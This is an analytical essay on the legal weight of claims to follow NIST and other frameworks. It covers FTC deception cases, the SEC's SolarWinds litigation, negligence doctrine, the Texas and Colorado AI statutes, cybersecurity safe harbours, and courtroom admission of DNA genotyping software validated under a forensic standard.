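In later guidance on health privacy, the FTC warned companies about "loose language suggesting some government imprimatur that doesn't exist". It explained that only one office in the Department of Health and Human Services can determine whether a company complies with HIPAA, and that falsely conveying official approval is illegal even if the company only implies it. In its advice on the SkyMed case, the FTC added that the department does not certify any company or product as "HIPAA compliant" or endorse private bodies that claim to do so. It described seals as "objective claims you need to substantiate".

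A false claim of NIST compliance is closely parallel to a false claim of HIPAA compliance, but it is worse in one respect, because no office can decide whether a company complies with the AI RMF, as one can for HIPAA. A vendor that puts NIST's name in a round blue badge next to the word "Compliant" suggests an official judgement that no official can make.

Companies that sell such badges can also be liable. The FTC gives the example of Tested Green, which sold environmental seals and certificates without evidence about its customers' practices. In a case against another company, ECM, the FTC proved in court that ECM had given business customers the means to deceive the public by supplying labels and certificates with false claims of biodegradability. A consultancy that sells "NIST AI RMF Certified" logos could similarly be liable for the impression its clients create with them.

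### False claims to belong to a programme

HIPAA is compulsory for the organisations it covers. The FTC's cases on the EU-U.S. Privacy Shield involved a voluntary scheme that let companies transfer personal data from the European Union to the United States in line with EU law. To take part, a company applied to the Department of Commerce, certified that it followed the scheme's principles and renewed its certification each year.

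PubKGroup's *FTC Settles Enforcement Actions Relating to Privacy Shield Certifications* reports that the FTC settled with five companies on 3 September 2019. Four had applied for Privacy Shield certification and told website visitors that they were certified, but according to the FTC they never finished the process. One of the four was TrueFace.ai, which sells facial-recognition services. The fifth company, EmpiriStat, let its certification lapse in 2018 but left the claim on its website. The FTC also alleged that EmpiriStat had not done the yearly check that its privacy policy was accurate and fully in effect.

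The FTC has acted against an AI company for a false claim about a voluntary framework, although the framework concerned privacy. "The program is voluntary," the agency wrote, but a company that says it participates must meet its requirements.

The Benton Institute's *Three Companies Agree to Settle FTC Charges They Falsely Claimed Participation* counts 39 FTC actions over false claims of participation in Safe Harbor, Privacy Shield's predecessor, before the first three over Privacy Shield. Later cases followed the same two patterns. In one batch of four, the FTC alleged that two companies had falsely claimed to participate and that two others had kept up their claims after their certifications lapsed.

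The FTC could bring so many of these cases because each depended on a simple record of whether the Department of Commerce had certified the company on a given date. NIST keeps no such record for the AI RMF, so a vendor that overstates its use of the framework is harder to catch than one that overstated its participation in Privacy Shield, unless the vendor claims to have a certificate.

### SEC v. SolarWinds

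The most detailed dispute over a claim to follow a NIST framework arose under securities law, which protects investors. SolarWinds sells network management software to companies and government agencies. In December 2020 it learned that attackers had hidden a back door in its Orion product. According to SolarWinds' *Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* (2024), nearly 18,000 customers had downloaded infected versions, and the attackers, whom the US government linked to Russia, used the back door against roughly 100 of them. The company's shares fell nearly 25% in two days.

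On 30 October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown. According to SolarWinds, the SEC had never before sued a public company in federal court over its cybersecurity disclosures, or charged a head of information security personally.

Part of the case concerned the Security Statement, a page on SolarWinds' website. There the company told customers that it "follows the NIST Cybersecurity Framework" and described its practices, including its rules on access and passwords. It also used the page as its official answer to customers' security questionnaires, so one sentence about a framework may have been enough to satisfy many buyers about the company's security.

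In its *Amended Complaint* (2024), the SEC compared these public statements with SolarWinds's internal records. No court ever ruled on whether its allegations were true. SolarWinds scored its own security against the Cybersecurity Framework, and the SEC alleged that scores of 0 and 1, at the bottom of the scale, kept recurring. The SEC also cited a 2019 check against NIST 800-53, a much more detailed catalogue of security controls, which found 21 of 325 controls in place (about 6%) and 198 absent (about 61%). The other 106 fell into neither group.

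These figures are weaker evidence against the word "follows" than they appear. The Cybersecurity Framework is meant to help companies assess their own security, so a company that gives itself a 0 has still used it. And the 2019 check used a different NIST document, which the sentence on the website did not mention. A customer who read that sentence would probably have expected much better security, but the SEC would have had to establish what "follows" promised before it could prove the promise false.

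On 18 July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed most of *Securities and Exchange Commn. v. SolarWinds Corp.* (2024). At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts alleged in a well-drafted complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The table shows the outcome for each part of the case.

| What the SEC challenged | Outcome in July 2024 |
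|---|---|
| Security Statement: access controls | Fraud claim went ahead |
| Security Statement: passwords | Fraud claim went ahead |
| Security Statement: "follows the NIST Cybersecurity Framework" | Left undecided, in footnote 31 |
| Press releases, blog posts and podcasts about security | Dismissed |
| Warnings to investors about the risk of attack | Dismissed |
| First reports to investors about the attack | Dismissed |
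| Internal accounting controls and disclosure controls | Dismissed |

The judge distinguished "corporate puffery" from statements that could support a fraud claim, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). He also rejected SolarWinds' argument that its Security Statement addressed customers, not investors, a defence that many AI vendors might hope to use. He held that the page was part of the "total mix of information" that the company gave the public because anyone could read it. A trust page that a sales team writes for procurement officers can therefore become evidence in a shareholder lawsuit.

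The judge could let the fraud claim proceed on access and passwords alone, and in footnote 31 he left open whether the sentence about NIST was also misleading. The case is therefore not authority either way on whether companies may safely claim to follow a framework.

The SolarWinds case shows why specific claims are easier to test. A court can compare a company's claim that it restricts access by employees' roles with its records of who had access to what, and it can compare a stated password rule with the passwords themselves. To test the claim that SolarWinds "follows the NIST Cybersecurity Framework", a court would first have to choose between at least two readings: that the company used the framework to assess itself, or that it had achieved most of the outcomes the framework describes. The low scores support the first reading and undermine the second.

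This creates an awkward incentive to be vague, since a company that describes its practices in detail gives investigators more to check than one that only names a framework. But ambiguity protects companies less under the FTC's rules. If reasonable customers could have taken the second reading, and it was false, the FTC could hold the company liable even if the first reading was true. The FTC also doesn't need to prove intent, whereas the main securities-fraud provision in the SolarWinds case requires intent or conscious disregard of the truth, although another provision requires only negligence.

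### How the case ended

SolarWinds asked for judgment without a trial in April 2025. By then the two sides had filed a joint statement of undisputed facts. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the SEC acknowledged in that filing that SolarWinds had implemented practices described in the Security Statement, including use of the Cybersecurity Framework and role-based access. The company called this "a remarkable change of tune" in a statement reproduced in MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025).

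This large concession fits the first reading of "follows", but it did not end the case, because a company can have a password rule and enforce it inconsistently. The SEC still opposed the request for judgment, according to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*. In July the parties told the court that they had reached a settlement, which the SEC's commissioners still had to approve.

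On 20 November 2025, the SEC dropped the case with prejudice, so it can't bring the same claims again. The SEC (2025) gave no reason beyond "the exercise of its discretion", and added that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. It neither said that the Security Statement had been accurate nor renounced the theory that a false security page can be securities fraud.

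Investors had more success in a separate lawsuit over SolarWinds's statements about its security, which the company agreed in 2022 to settle for $26 million. Public claims about security can therefore be expensive for a company after a breach. But the settlement is weak evidence that the sentence on the NIST framework was deceptive, because the investors' complaint covered much more and the merits were never decided.

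### Do such suits punish honest self-assessment?

Critics of the SEC's case against SolarWinds worried about its effect on security work. Four groups filed briefs supporting dismissal, according to Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement*. The firm itself wrote the brief for one of those groups, which was made up of former government officials. SolarWinds told the court that such briefs had explained how the SEC's positions would harm cybersecurity. It also objected that publishing details of its weaknesses would have given attackers a road map.

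An understandable worry is that companies will stop assessing themselves honestly if regulators can use the results against them. Suppose an AI company asks its engineers to score its systems honestly against the AI RMF, and every score is zero. If a regulator can later quote those scores in a fraud complaint, the company's lawyers may advise against scoring anything, or may insist on reviewing the scores first. The engineers then learn to write 2 when they mean 0, which leaves customers worse off because the company has lost its best means of finding out what to fix.

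Internal documents can also make a company look worse than it is. Security staff often describe problems bluntly because they want money to fix them. SolarWinds accused the SEC of "cherry-picking" snippets and ignoring documents that showed the company doing what it had promised. The SEC's later concessions give that complaint some weight.

But low scores alone would not have supported a fraud claim. The SEC's theory depended on the difference between what SolarWinds knew and what it told the public. A company with poor scores can keep them private and say, "We use the NIST Cybersecurity Framework to assess our security and plan improvements." That sentence is true whatever the scores are, doesn't reveal weaknesses to attackers, and lets engineers score honestly. A sales team might resist it because it is less impressive than saying the company "follows" the framework.

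Companies that avoid self-assessment can also face deception charges. SkyMed never checked what its open database contained, so it had no embarrassing report about it. The FTC still alleged that the company's reassurance to customers was deceptive because it had no reasonable basis. A vendor that claims its AI is fair without having tested it would be open to the same charge. Ignorance helps a company more in a securities case that requires proof of intent, so the critics have a stronger point there. Regulators could reduce the harm by relying mainly on evidence of what a company did and treating its frank self-criticism with some caution.

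### Enforcement against AI claims

Regulators have pursued companies for misleading statements about AI, a practice known as AI washing. In September 2024 the FTC launched a group of cases called Operation AI Comply. In *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026), Fleischaker, of the law firm Holland & Knight, counts more than a dozen further FTC cases in 2025 against companies that allegedly exaggerated or invented what their AI could do. The SEC brought its first such cases in 2024, against investment advisers that misrepresented their use of AI, and shareholders have also sued.

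The National Advertising Division, an industry self-regulatory body, reviews advertising for accuracy, but its decisions do not have the force of law. Protzmann's *AI Washing and the Law* describes three of its cases. Apple had advertised AI features as "Available Now" before releasing them. Google's promotional material for Gemini implied smoother real-time performance than the AI might consistently deliver. Microsoft had based productivity claims on Copilot users' perceptions, without objective data.

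Neither Fleischaker nor Protzmann describes a case about a company claiming to follow, comply with or be certified under an AI framework. Both focus on prominent cases and general trends, so a smaller action may exist, perhaps by a state attorney general or as one count in a longer complaint. But the well-known cases concern what AI products can do and when they will be available. Claims about how a company governs its AI have attracted much less attention.

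This may be partly because false claims about capability are easier to prove. An investigator can check whether a feature was on sale on a certain day. Customers also notice and complain when a product doesn't do what the advertisement promised. But they may not find out for years, if ever, that a supplier never did the risk assessment it claimed to have done.

Fleischaker reports two trends that would nevertheless make a case about a framework easier to bring. Many of the FTC's recent AI cases concern marketing to other businesses, where most framework claims appear. The FTC has also revived the doctrine it used against ECM, and has charged vendors that supplied others with misleading marketing material. It could use the same approach against the consultant who sells a certificate as well as the company that displays it. Claims in government contracts fall under separate laws on false statements.

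The FTC's leaders said in 2025 that they were moving away from novel legal theories towards established ones, according to Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*. A case over the word "aligned" would be fairly novel, and the FTC might need a survey to prove what buyers thought the word meant. A case over a false claim of certification would need only the theory from BetterHelp and SkyMed. If a regulator acts on a claim about an AI framework, the first target is therefore more likely to be a company that invented a certificate than one that exaggerated its alignment, even though exaggerated alignment is probably far more common.

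## Does following a framework protect a company in court?

Following a framework can help a company defend itself in court, but in an ordinary American lawsuit it is only one piece of evidence. Some statutes let a company escape liability partly because it followed a framework. Texas has such a law for AI, and lawyers interpret it in conflicting ways.

### Custom and reasonable care

People harmed by an AI system can sue for negligence. They must prove that the company owed them a duty of reasonable care, that it failed to take that care, and that this failure caused the harm. Reasonable care means the precautions a sensible company would take, given how likely and serious the harm is and how much it would cost to prevent. According to Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026), these traditional principles are likely to govern cases about AI-assisted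 decisions too.

Defendants often argue that they did what everyone else in their trade does. The classic American ruling on that argument is *The T.J. Hooper*, from 1932. Two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off the Atlantic coast. Radio forecasts would have warned the crews to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few tug owners supplied one. The appeals court still held the tug company liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade can be slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts must ultimately decide what is required.

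Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, following a custom is evidence of reasonable care and departing from one is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive.

A NIST framework isn't quite a custom, because it records what an agency recommends, not what companies do. Judges can still let juries hear about such recommendations. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, quotes a 2012 federal ruling in a case against a cruise line. The court said advisory guidelines, "while not conclusive, are admissible" on the standard of care.

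Suppose the careless firm from the hiring example sells hospitals a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The firm tests the tool, finds that it often ranks women with heart attacks too low, records this in a memo and ships the tool the same week. When a patient dies, the firm can tell the jury that it followed the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which calls for evaluating bias and documenting the results. But the jury will also see the memo and may well conclude that a sensible company would have fixed the tool or at least warned the hospital.

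The memo could also expose the firm to punitive damages. Fryc reports that courts have often, but not always, treated following industry standards as a sign of good faith. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), for example, the manufacturer had followed industry standards but knew of a remaining risk and neither warned people nor fixed it.

Claimants can also sue over a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let product-liability claims go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026). Most states let juries consider industry standards in product cases. Fryc concludes that following NIST or ISO standards "can prove dispositive" in most such cases involving AI. That seems too strong because the authorities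 Fryc cites mostly treat standards as evidence that a jury may weigh.

### When the claimant cites the framework

The rule on custom lets claimants use a framework too. In data-breach cases, their lawyers routinely cite NIST's Cybersecurity Framework as the benchmark for generally accepted security practices, according to the trade publication Forkast.

A company's public statements about itself can be used against it in court. In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026), a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, expects defendants to argue that no settled standard for AI existed when they acted. She expects claimants to respond by citing the company's own policies and public statements as a duty it took on and failed to meet. A company that states on its website "We follow the NIST AI RMF" will find it harder to argue that it had no standard to follow. Och still advises companies to have AI policies, but realistic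 ones that they can show they carried out.

Frameworks can also help claimants prove that a harm was foreseeable, which negligence requires. NIST's Generative AI Profile lists twelve risks, including confidently stated false output. A company that claims to have worked through the profile can't easily argue that one of those risks was unforeseeable.

A framework is less useful for proving causation. If a company skipped a subcategory that calls only for documentation, the claimant still has to show that writing the document would have prevented the injury. A skipped test is easier to connect to the injury, provided the test would have revealed the fault and a sensible company would then have acted on it.

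Recent complaints against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, show how claimants plead a departure from industry standards. In January 2026 a woman in South Carolina sued after Grok allegedly altered a photo of her, fully clothed, to show her in a revealing bikini, and posted the result publicly. Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of her and others, alleges that xAI lacked these standard safeguards:

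- filtering sexual and abusive images out of the training data
- hiring outside experts to try to defeat the safeguards before release
- blocking prompts that are likely to produce such images
- checking each image before anyone sees it

The negligence claim lists the failure to adopt them as a breach of duty.

The complaint cites what OpenAI and Google have published about their own products, rather than NIST, as evidence of the industry standard. This makes sense because it is easier to establish whether xAI filtered its training data than whether it "evaluated" a risk. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in March for three other claimants, also has a section on industry-standard guardrails. MLex's *X.AI faces amended US claims over Grok deepfakes* (2026) reports that an amended complaint repeated the claim that Grok had failed to conform to industry standards. All of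 these claims are allegations rather than findings.

Neither Fryc nor Och names a ruling that relies on the AI RMF. Fryc says judges already use it and similar documents to decide what reasonable care requires, but the two rulings Fryc quotes on this point date from 2000 and 2012, and NIST published the AI RMF in 2023. Och says only that courts are likely to draw on voluntary frameworks among other sources. A judge in a less prominent case may already have relied on the AI RMF. For now, Fryc's claim is better treated as a forecast, which is plausible given how courts have handled other guidelines.

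### What the Texas law says

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans a few uses of AI, such as developing or deploying a system with intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state attorney general can sue, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not.

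Section 552.105(e) of the Texas Business and Commerce Code sets out when a defendant is not liable. The text, in Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), has two grounds. The first applies when someone else used the defendant's system in a prohibited way. The second applies when the defendant "discovers a violation of this chapter through" one of four routes:

- (A) feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred
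- (B) testing, including red-team testing, in which people attack a system to find its faults
- (C) following guidelines from state agencies
- (D) "if the defendant substantially complies with" the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised AI risk-management framework, "an internal review process"

Without its condition about NIST, (D) covers a defendant that discovers a violation through "an internal review process." The condition limits which defendants may use that route. If compliance were a defence by itself, those last four words would have no function. The clause's placement supports this reading, because the legislature put it inside the ground about discovering violations rather than adding a third ground.

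Law firms have described the clause in different ways. DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) presents substantial compliance as a separate safe harbour, but its quotation from the statute leaves the final phrase, "an internal review process", unconnected to the rest. Fryc also describes a defence for companies that comply with a framework. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* instead says that a company is not liable for a violation it discovers through a risk review if it substantially complies with a framework. Shook's version fits the text. A court could still decide that the legislature meant something broader and drafted it badly, but it would have to disregard four words of the statute.

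The readings diverge in the following hypothetical case. A company sells landlords a generative AI tool that rates rental applications, and one of its managers secretly sets the tool to mark down applicants of a particular religion. Assume that the law treats the manager's intent as the company's and the company does not cure the violation in time.

| What happens | Compliance only opens the internal-review route | Compliance is a defence by itself |
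|---|---|---|
| An internal review finds the setting, and the company substantially complies with NIST's profile | Not liable | Not liable |
| An internal review finds the setting, but the company follows no framework | Liable | Liable |
| A red-team test finds the setting, and the company follows no framework | Not liable | Not liable |
| The company learns of the setting only from the attorney general, but substantially complies with NIST's profile | Liable | Not liable |

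In the last case, the company might argue that the attorney general's notice was "feedback" from a person who believed a violation had occurred. A court would probably reject this argument. The attorney general has to send every defendant a notice before suing, so if the notice counted as feedback, nobody could ever be liable.

The third row shows that the NIST clause matters little on the narrower reading, because a company that tests its systems or listens to complaints can use another route. Strangely, the subsection requires the company to discover the violation but not to fix it. On a literal reading, the company in the third row could leave the setting in place and still not be liable, though a judge might well find a way to avoid that result.

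The defence matters less than the summaries suggest for several other reasons. Some of the act's main prohibitions on companies require intent, and a company usually knows what it intended without an internal review, unless an employee acted in secret. Consumers also can't sue under the act, so the defence applies to the attorney general's cases and not to an injured person's negligence claim. Shook adds that the act does not protect employees or job applicants. The hiring firms from the earlier example therefore wouldn't need the defence for their ranking tools, and couldn't use it against an applicant's lawsuit under other laws.

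### What "substantially complies" could mean

In law, substantial compliance normally means meeting a rule's essential requirements and missing only minor ones. NIST's Generative AI Profile, like the AI RMF it builds on, has no requirements. Texas has attached a legal consequence to complying with the Profile, but FTC staff take the view that nobody can comply with a document of this kind.

A court would have to decide what the phrase means, and it could start by counting the actions each company took. The profile lists just over 200 suggested actions. Suppose the rental company took 150 of them but never compared its ratings across religions, while a competitor took only the 60 that mattered most for its product, including that comparison. The rental company would have the higher count, even though the competitor did more about the risk that led to the lawsuit.

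A court could instead ask whether the company dealt sensibly with the risks that mattered for its product. This would be a better test, but it is close to asking whether the company took reasonable care, so the reference to NIST would add little. The court could also accept any orderly process that covers the AI RMF's four functions, but then most large companies could qualify, including many careless ones.

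The Texas act doesn't say who has to prove compliance. Defendants usually have to prove the facts that excuse them, so the burden would probably fall on the company. The company would produce the internal table that matches its practices to the profile, its test records, and an expert to testify that these amount to substantial compliance. The attorney general could hire an expert who disagreed. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can also demand the metrics the company uses, the system's known limitations and a description of how the company monitors it. A company that relies on this defence puts its own records in dispute, and blunt internal scores like those in the SolarWinds case could undermine the defence.

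The company also has some choice over which framework it cites. The act accepts any "nationally or internationally recognized" framework but does not define recognition or require anyone to keep a list. A defendant could look for the framework that best matches what it had already done. A judge could limit this by asking for evidence that the company was using the framework before the violation came to light.

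### Colorado's law, which never took effect

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have given frameworks a larger role. It covered high-risk systems, which play a substantial part in important decisions such as hiring or lending. The act (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

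The act required a company that used a high-risk system to run a risk-management programme, which Fryc says had to align with the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. If the company did this and met the act's other duties, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

The act also gave a company an affirmative defence if it discovered and cured the violation and was "otherwise in compliance" with a designated framework. The wording reproduced by the insurance publisher IRMI names the AI RMF "and" ISO/IEC 42001, which suggests that a company choosing that option needed both. This defence was stricter than the one in Texas. The careless hiring firm found a gap between men and women and shipped its tool anyway, so it would have failed the requirement to cure the violation, however well it followed NIST.

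No company ever used the defence, because Colorado replaced the act before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but called for changes to it, and the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI sued to block it, and the attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcing it. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although the firm warned in May that xAI's suit could delay it.

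Colorado's replacement law requires companies to tell people when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them, explain unfavourable outcomes and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops the earlier duty of care, risk-management programmes and affirmative defences. Instead, until 2030, companies get 60 days to fix a violation, though the attorney general can deny that chance to a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

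Shook welcomes the change as a move towards clear rules and away from "papering defenses through assessments and risk frameworks". *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, objects that the legislature removed important safety and testing requirements. The two are discussing different parts of the old act, and Colorado could have dropped the defence but kept the compulsory impact assessments. The assessments would have made companies look for discrimination whether or not anyone sued them, while the defence mattered only to companies already facing legal action.

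Fryc's survey, which predates the repeal, covers AI laws in three other states. Montana requires companies that deploy AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk-management framework that takes outside standards into account. California's law on the most advanced AI models, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose how far, if at all, they incorporate national and international standards. New York has passed a similar disclosure rule. As Fryc describes them, none of these three clauses excuses a violation. With Colorado's defence gone, Texas is the only one of the five states where following a framework can help defeat liability under the AI law itself.

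### Older safe harbours for cybersecurity

State legislatures tried this approach on data breaches first. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies an affirmative defence to tort claims that blame a breach on their poor security. To use it, a company must have created, maintained and complied with a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a framework on the state's list. The list includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, but also documents with much more specific controls, such as NIST 800-53.

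Under Ohio law, the appropriate scale of a security programme depends on the company's size and complexity, the sensitivity of its data, the cost of security tools and the resources it has. The FTC uses similar factors to decide whether security is reasonable, so a company that can prove the Ohio defence could often have shown reasonable care without it. The law still helps because it specifies which documents the court should compare the programme with, and this makes the result easier to predict.

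Two states passed narrower versions in 2021. Connecticut protects companies with a qualifying programme from punitive damages but leaves them liable for the harm itself. Utah offers a full defence but withholds it from a company that knew of a threat, failed to act on it within a reasonable time and then suffered a breach because of it. A rule like Utah's would deny the defence to the careless firm, whose memo shows it knew about the problem before it shipped the tool.

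We can learn more from these laws about drafting than about results. Ohio doesn't make companies report on their security programmes, so its law produces no data on whether the programmes improved. Comparing breach rates across states would be difficult, since many companies run one security programme for the whole country. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because the AI RMF has nothing as specific as the controls in NIST 800-53.

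### Do these defences reward care or paperwork?

Legislators who offer such defences hope companies will spend money on managing risk before anyone gets hurt. Risk management is expensive, and a company may hesitate to pay for it if a jury can still find it negligent in hindsight. A defence that covers violations a company discovers on its own also gives it a reason to look for them. This partly answers the worry, which critics raised about the SolarWinds case, that honest self-assessment only supplies evidence to the other side.

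Companies may do much of the work of following a framework even where the law offers them no defence for it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that companies in Colorado will keep using governance frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care, even though the state no longer requires risk programmes or offers a defence for them. If Goodwin is right, a defence partly rewards companies for something they would have done without it. Goodwin advises companies on such programmes and so has an interest in the prediction, but the reasoning is sound because the records companies keep are useful in many kinds of lawsuit.

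The more serious objection is that a defence can weaken a vendor's fear of a penalty, and in Burnat and Davidson's model that fear is what makes the vendor reduce harm. How much the fear weakens depends on what the company has to prove. To qualify for Colorado's repealed defence, a company had to find the problem and fix it. Under the broader reading of the Texas clause, it would only need to show that its practices resemble a document that sets no requirements, which both the careful and the careless hiring firm could argue.

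Some 2026 state bills show the same contrast. Washington's HB 2157 would presume that a company conforms with the statute if it follows the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. The EU also presumes conformity for products that meet certain standards, but those standards contain requirements. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect AI developers from product-liability suits on stricter terms. A developer would have to test and audit its system and give the state attorney general a data sheet that includes red-team results and the steps it took in response. An official could then compare what the developer knew with what it did. The same bills set much looser terms for companies that deploy AI, which could qualify with a risk-management framework that incorporates outside standards.

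## What happens when a standard is cited to get software evidence admitted at trial?

American prosecutors cite a published standard to persuade judges to admit the output of DNA software as evidence. Unlike the AI RMF, this standard contains requirements that a laboratory can meet, but a study published in April 2026 found that weak testing can also meet them.

### What the software computes

When several people handle a gun, they leave a mixture of DNA on it, and analysts often can't tell which parts came from whom. Probabilistic genotyping software compares the mixture with a suspect's DNA and calculates a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the mixture if the suspect contributed to it, divided by the probability of seeing it if an unrelated person did instead. A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

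Suppose a laboratory would see its result at one place in the genome 80% of the time if the suspect contributed and 4% of the time if a stranger did. The ratio of these probabilities is 20. Laboratories examine many places, and if the results are independent, the ratios multiply. Ten places with a ratio of 20 each give a combined ratio of about 10 trillion.

The ratio is not the probability that the suspect contributed. If the ratio is 1,000, and 10,000 other people were each as likely as the suspect to have touched the gun, the chance that the suspect touched it is only about 9%. With a ratio of 10 trillion, the distinction hardly matters, provided the calculation is right.

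The calculation depends partly on the analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to the mixture. Suppose that raising it from two people to three changes the probabilities at each place to 60% and 15%. The ratio at each place falls to 4, and the total falls from 10 trillion to about 1 million. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022) lists other influences on reliability, including the quantity and quality of the DNA and the presence of close relatives in the sample.

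The two leading programs are TrueAllele, from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, which New Zealand's Institute of Environmental Science and Research (ESR) developed with an Australian forensic laboratory. STRmix's developers say 91 US laboratories were using it by March 2025.

### How a judge decides

Federal courts and some state courts apply the Daubert test, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case. The party offering the evidence must show that its method is more likely than not to be reliable. Judges usually consider five factors:

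- whether anyone can test the method
- whether other scientists have reviewed it
- how often it gives wrong answers
- whether standards govern its use
- whether the relevant scientific community accepts it

Judges in other states use the older Frye test, under which they mainly consider whether a method is generally accepted in its field. Under both tests, the judge decides only whether the jury may hear the evidence, and the jury decides whether to believe it.

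Compliance with a standard directly supports the fourth Daubert factor and can help show general acceptance. It is also convenient for judges, because a judge who can't assess the statistics can still read a document that lists each clause of a standard beside the developer's answer. That convenience is a reason to worry about the kind of deference that Edelman and colleagues found in discrimination cases.

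### The Anderson case

Pennsylvania police found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's ID, and prosecutors charged him with possessing the gun illegally. The state police laboratory found several people's DNA on the gun and could not say whether any of it was Anderson's. Cybergenetics ran the laboratory's data through its TrueAllele software and reported a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion.

In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), Anderson asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania to exclude a result from Cybergenetics' TrueAllele software. The company's founder, Mark Perlin, testified that it had written a document showing "paragraph by paragraph" how TrueAllele complied with ASB 018, a standard for validating such software, or testing it before use in real cases. The court accepted this self-declaration and found that the government had established compliance.

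A general statement about testing could be enough to persuade a judge that software met a standard. ASB 018 requires a laboratory to check its software settings on different data from those it used to choose them. Cybergenetics answered in the document that "[s]ufficient testing is done on a variety of data sets" before it releases new software. The judge said this seemingly satisfied the clause and noted that Anderson had not refuted it. He then counted compliance again as evidence of general acceptance.

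The government had other evidence. It identified 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed, although Perlin had helped write seven of those. In one study, from 2014, the false positive rate was 0.005%. Five other programs produced ratios similar to TrueAllele's for the DNA on the gun.

On 26 March 2026, in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision and called TrueAllele "reliable enough". It described the compliance document more cautiously, as a summary of TrueAllele's "positions", and said that Anderson could dispute them through cross-examination at trial. But he had pleaded guilty after losing his motion, so there was no trial at which to cross-examine.

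The defence could not inspect TrueAllele's source code, but it received the algorithm and a log of changes to the code, and could run the program on about 27,000 other DNA profiles. The appeals court held that this was enough to look for wrong answers. One of Anderson's experts had seen source code in an earlier case, under a protective order, but did not identify a specific error in it. Still, a defence team with limited time could easily miss a fault that appears only under rare conditions.

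According to the district court's summary, New York's highest court counted approval by NIST and others in TrueAllele's favour in a 2022 ruling. But NIST's review of DNA mixture analysis, in both its 2021 draft and its 2024 final version, found too little public data for outsiders to assess such software independently. The Third Circuit said that additional outside review had never been decisive under Daubert.

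### What the 2026 study found

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines what compliance with ASB 018 guarantees. The standard, which the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published in 2020, requires validation by the developer and a further "internal" validation by each laboratory. The paper studies five internal validation reports on STRmix from a public repository, more than 280 pages in all. Two come from New York City and one each from Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County, Florida, and they date from 2016 to 2024.

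The researchers extracted every "shall" statement about internal validation from the standard. They then looked in each report for a passage that could satisfy it, choosing the most permissive reading where the wording was ambiguous. Any documented study automatically meets five of the 16 requirements they list. Two of those five have no effect because the standard defines the developer's validation so broadly that a laboratory's study can't go beyond it.

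All five reports passed. The researchers then worked out the standard's aims from its text and an accompanying factsheet, and compared the reports with those aims.

| Aim of the standard | What the reports did | Wording that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Test the software together with its user | Two used the true number of contributors, not an analyst's estimate | Accuracy and user inputs appear in separate clauses |
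| Judge results against levels set in advance | They often called results "high" or "expected" without giving a pass mark | "Predetermined specifications" appears only in a definition |
| Test enough samples of the right kinds | All five tested accuracy only on DNA from one person | Studies must be "sufficient", which the standard doesn't define |
| Set limits on the software's use | None used errors to rule out any type of sample | No clause requires a laboratory to state limits |
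| Let outsiders check the work | They often described samples vaguely, as "varying" | Laboratories must keep records, but the standard doesn't specify the details |

The first row matters because analysts often get the number of contributors wrong. In New York's 2021 report, they underestimated it for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software's results wrongly favored excluding some true contributors. The Maryland and Palm Beach laboratories avoided this source of error in their main tests by giving the software the correct number. They could do so because ASB 018 requires laboratories only to "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, not to measure how much it reduces accuracy.

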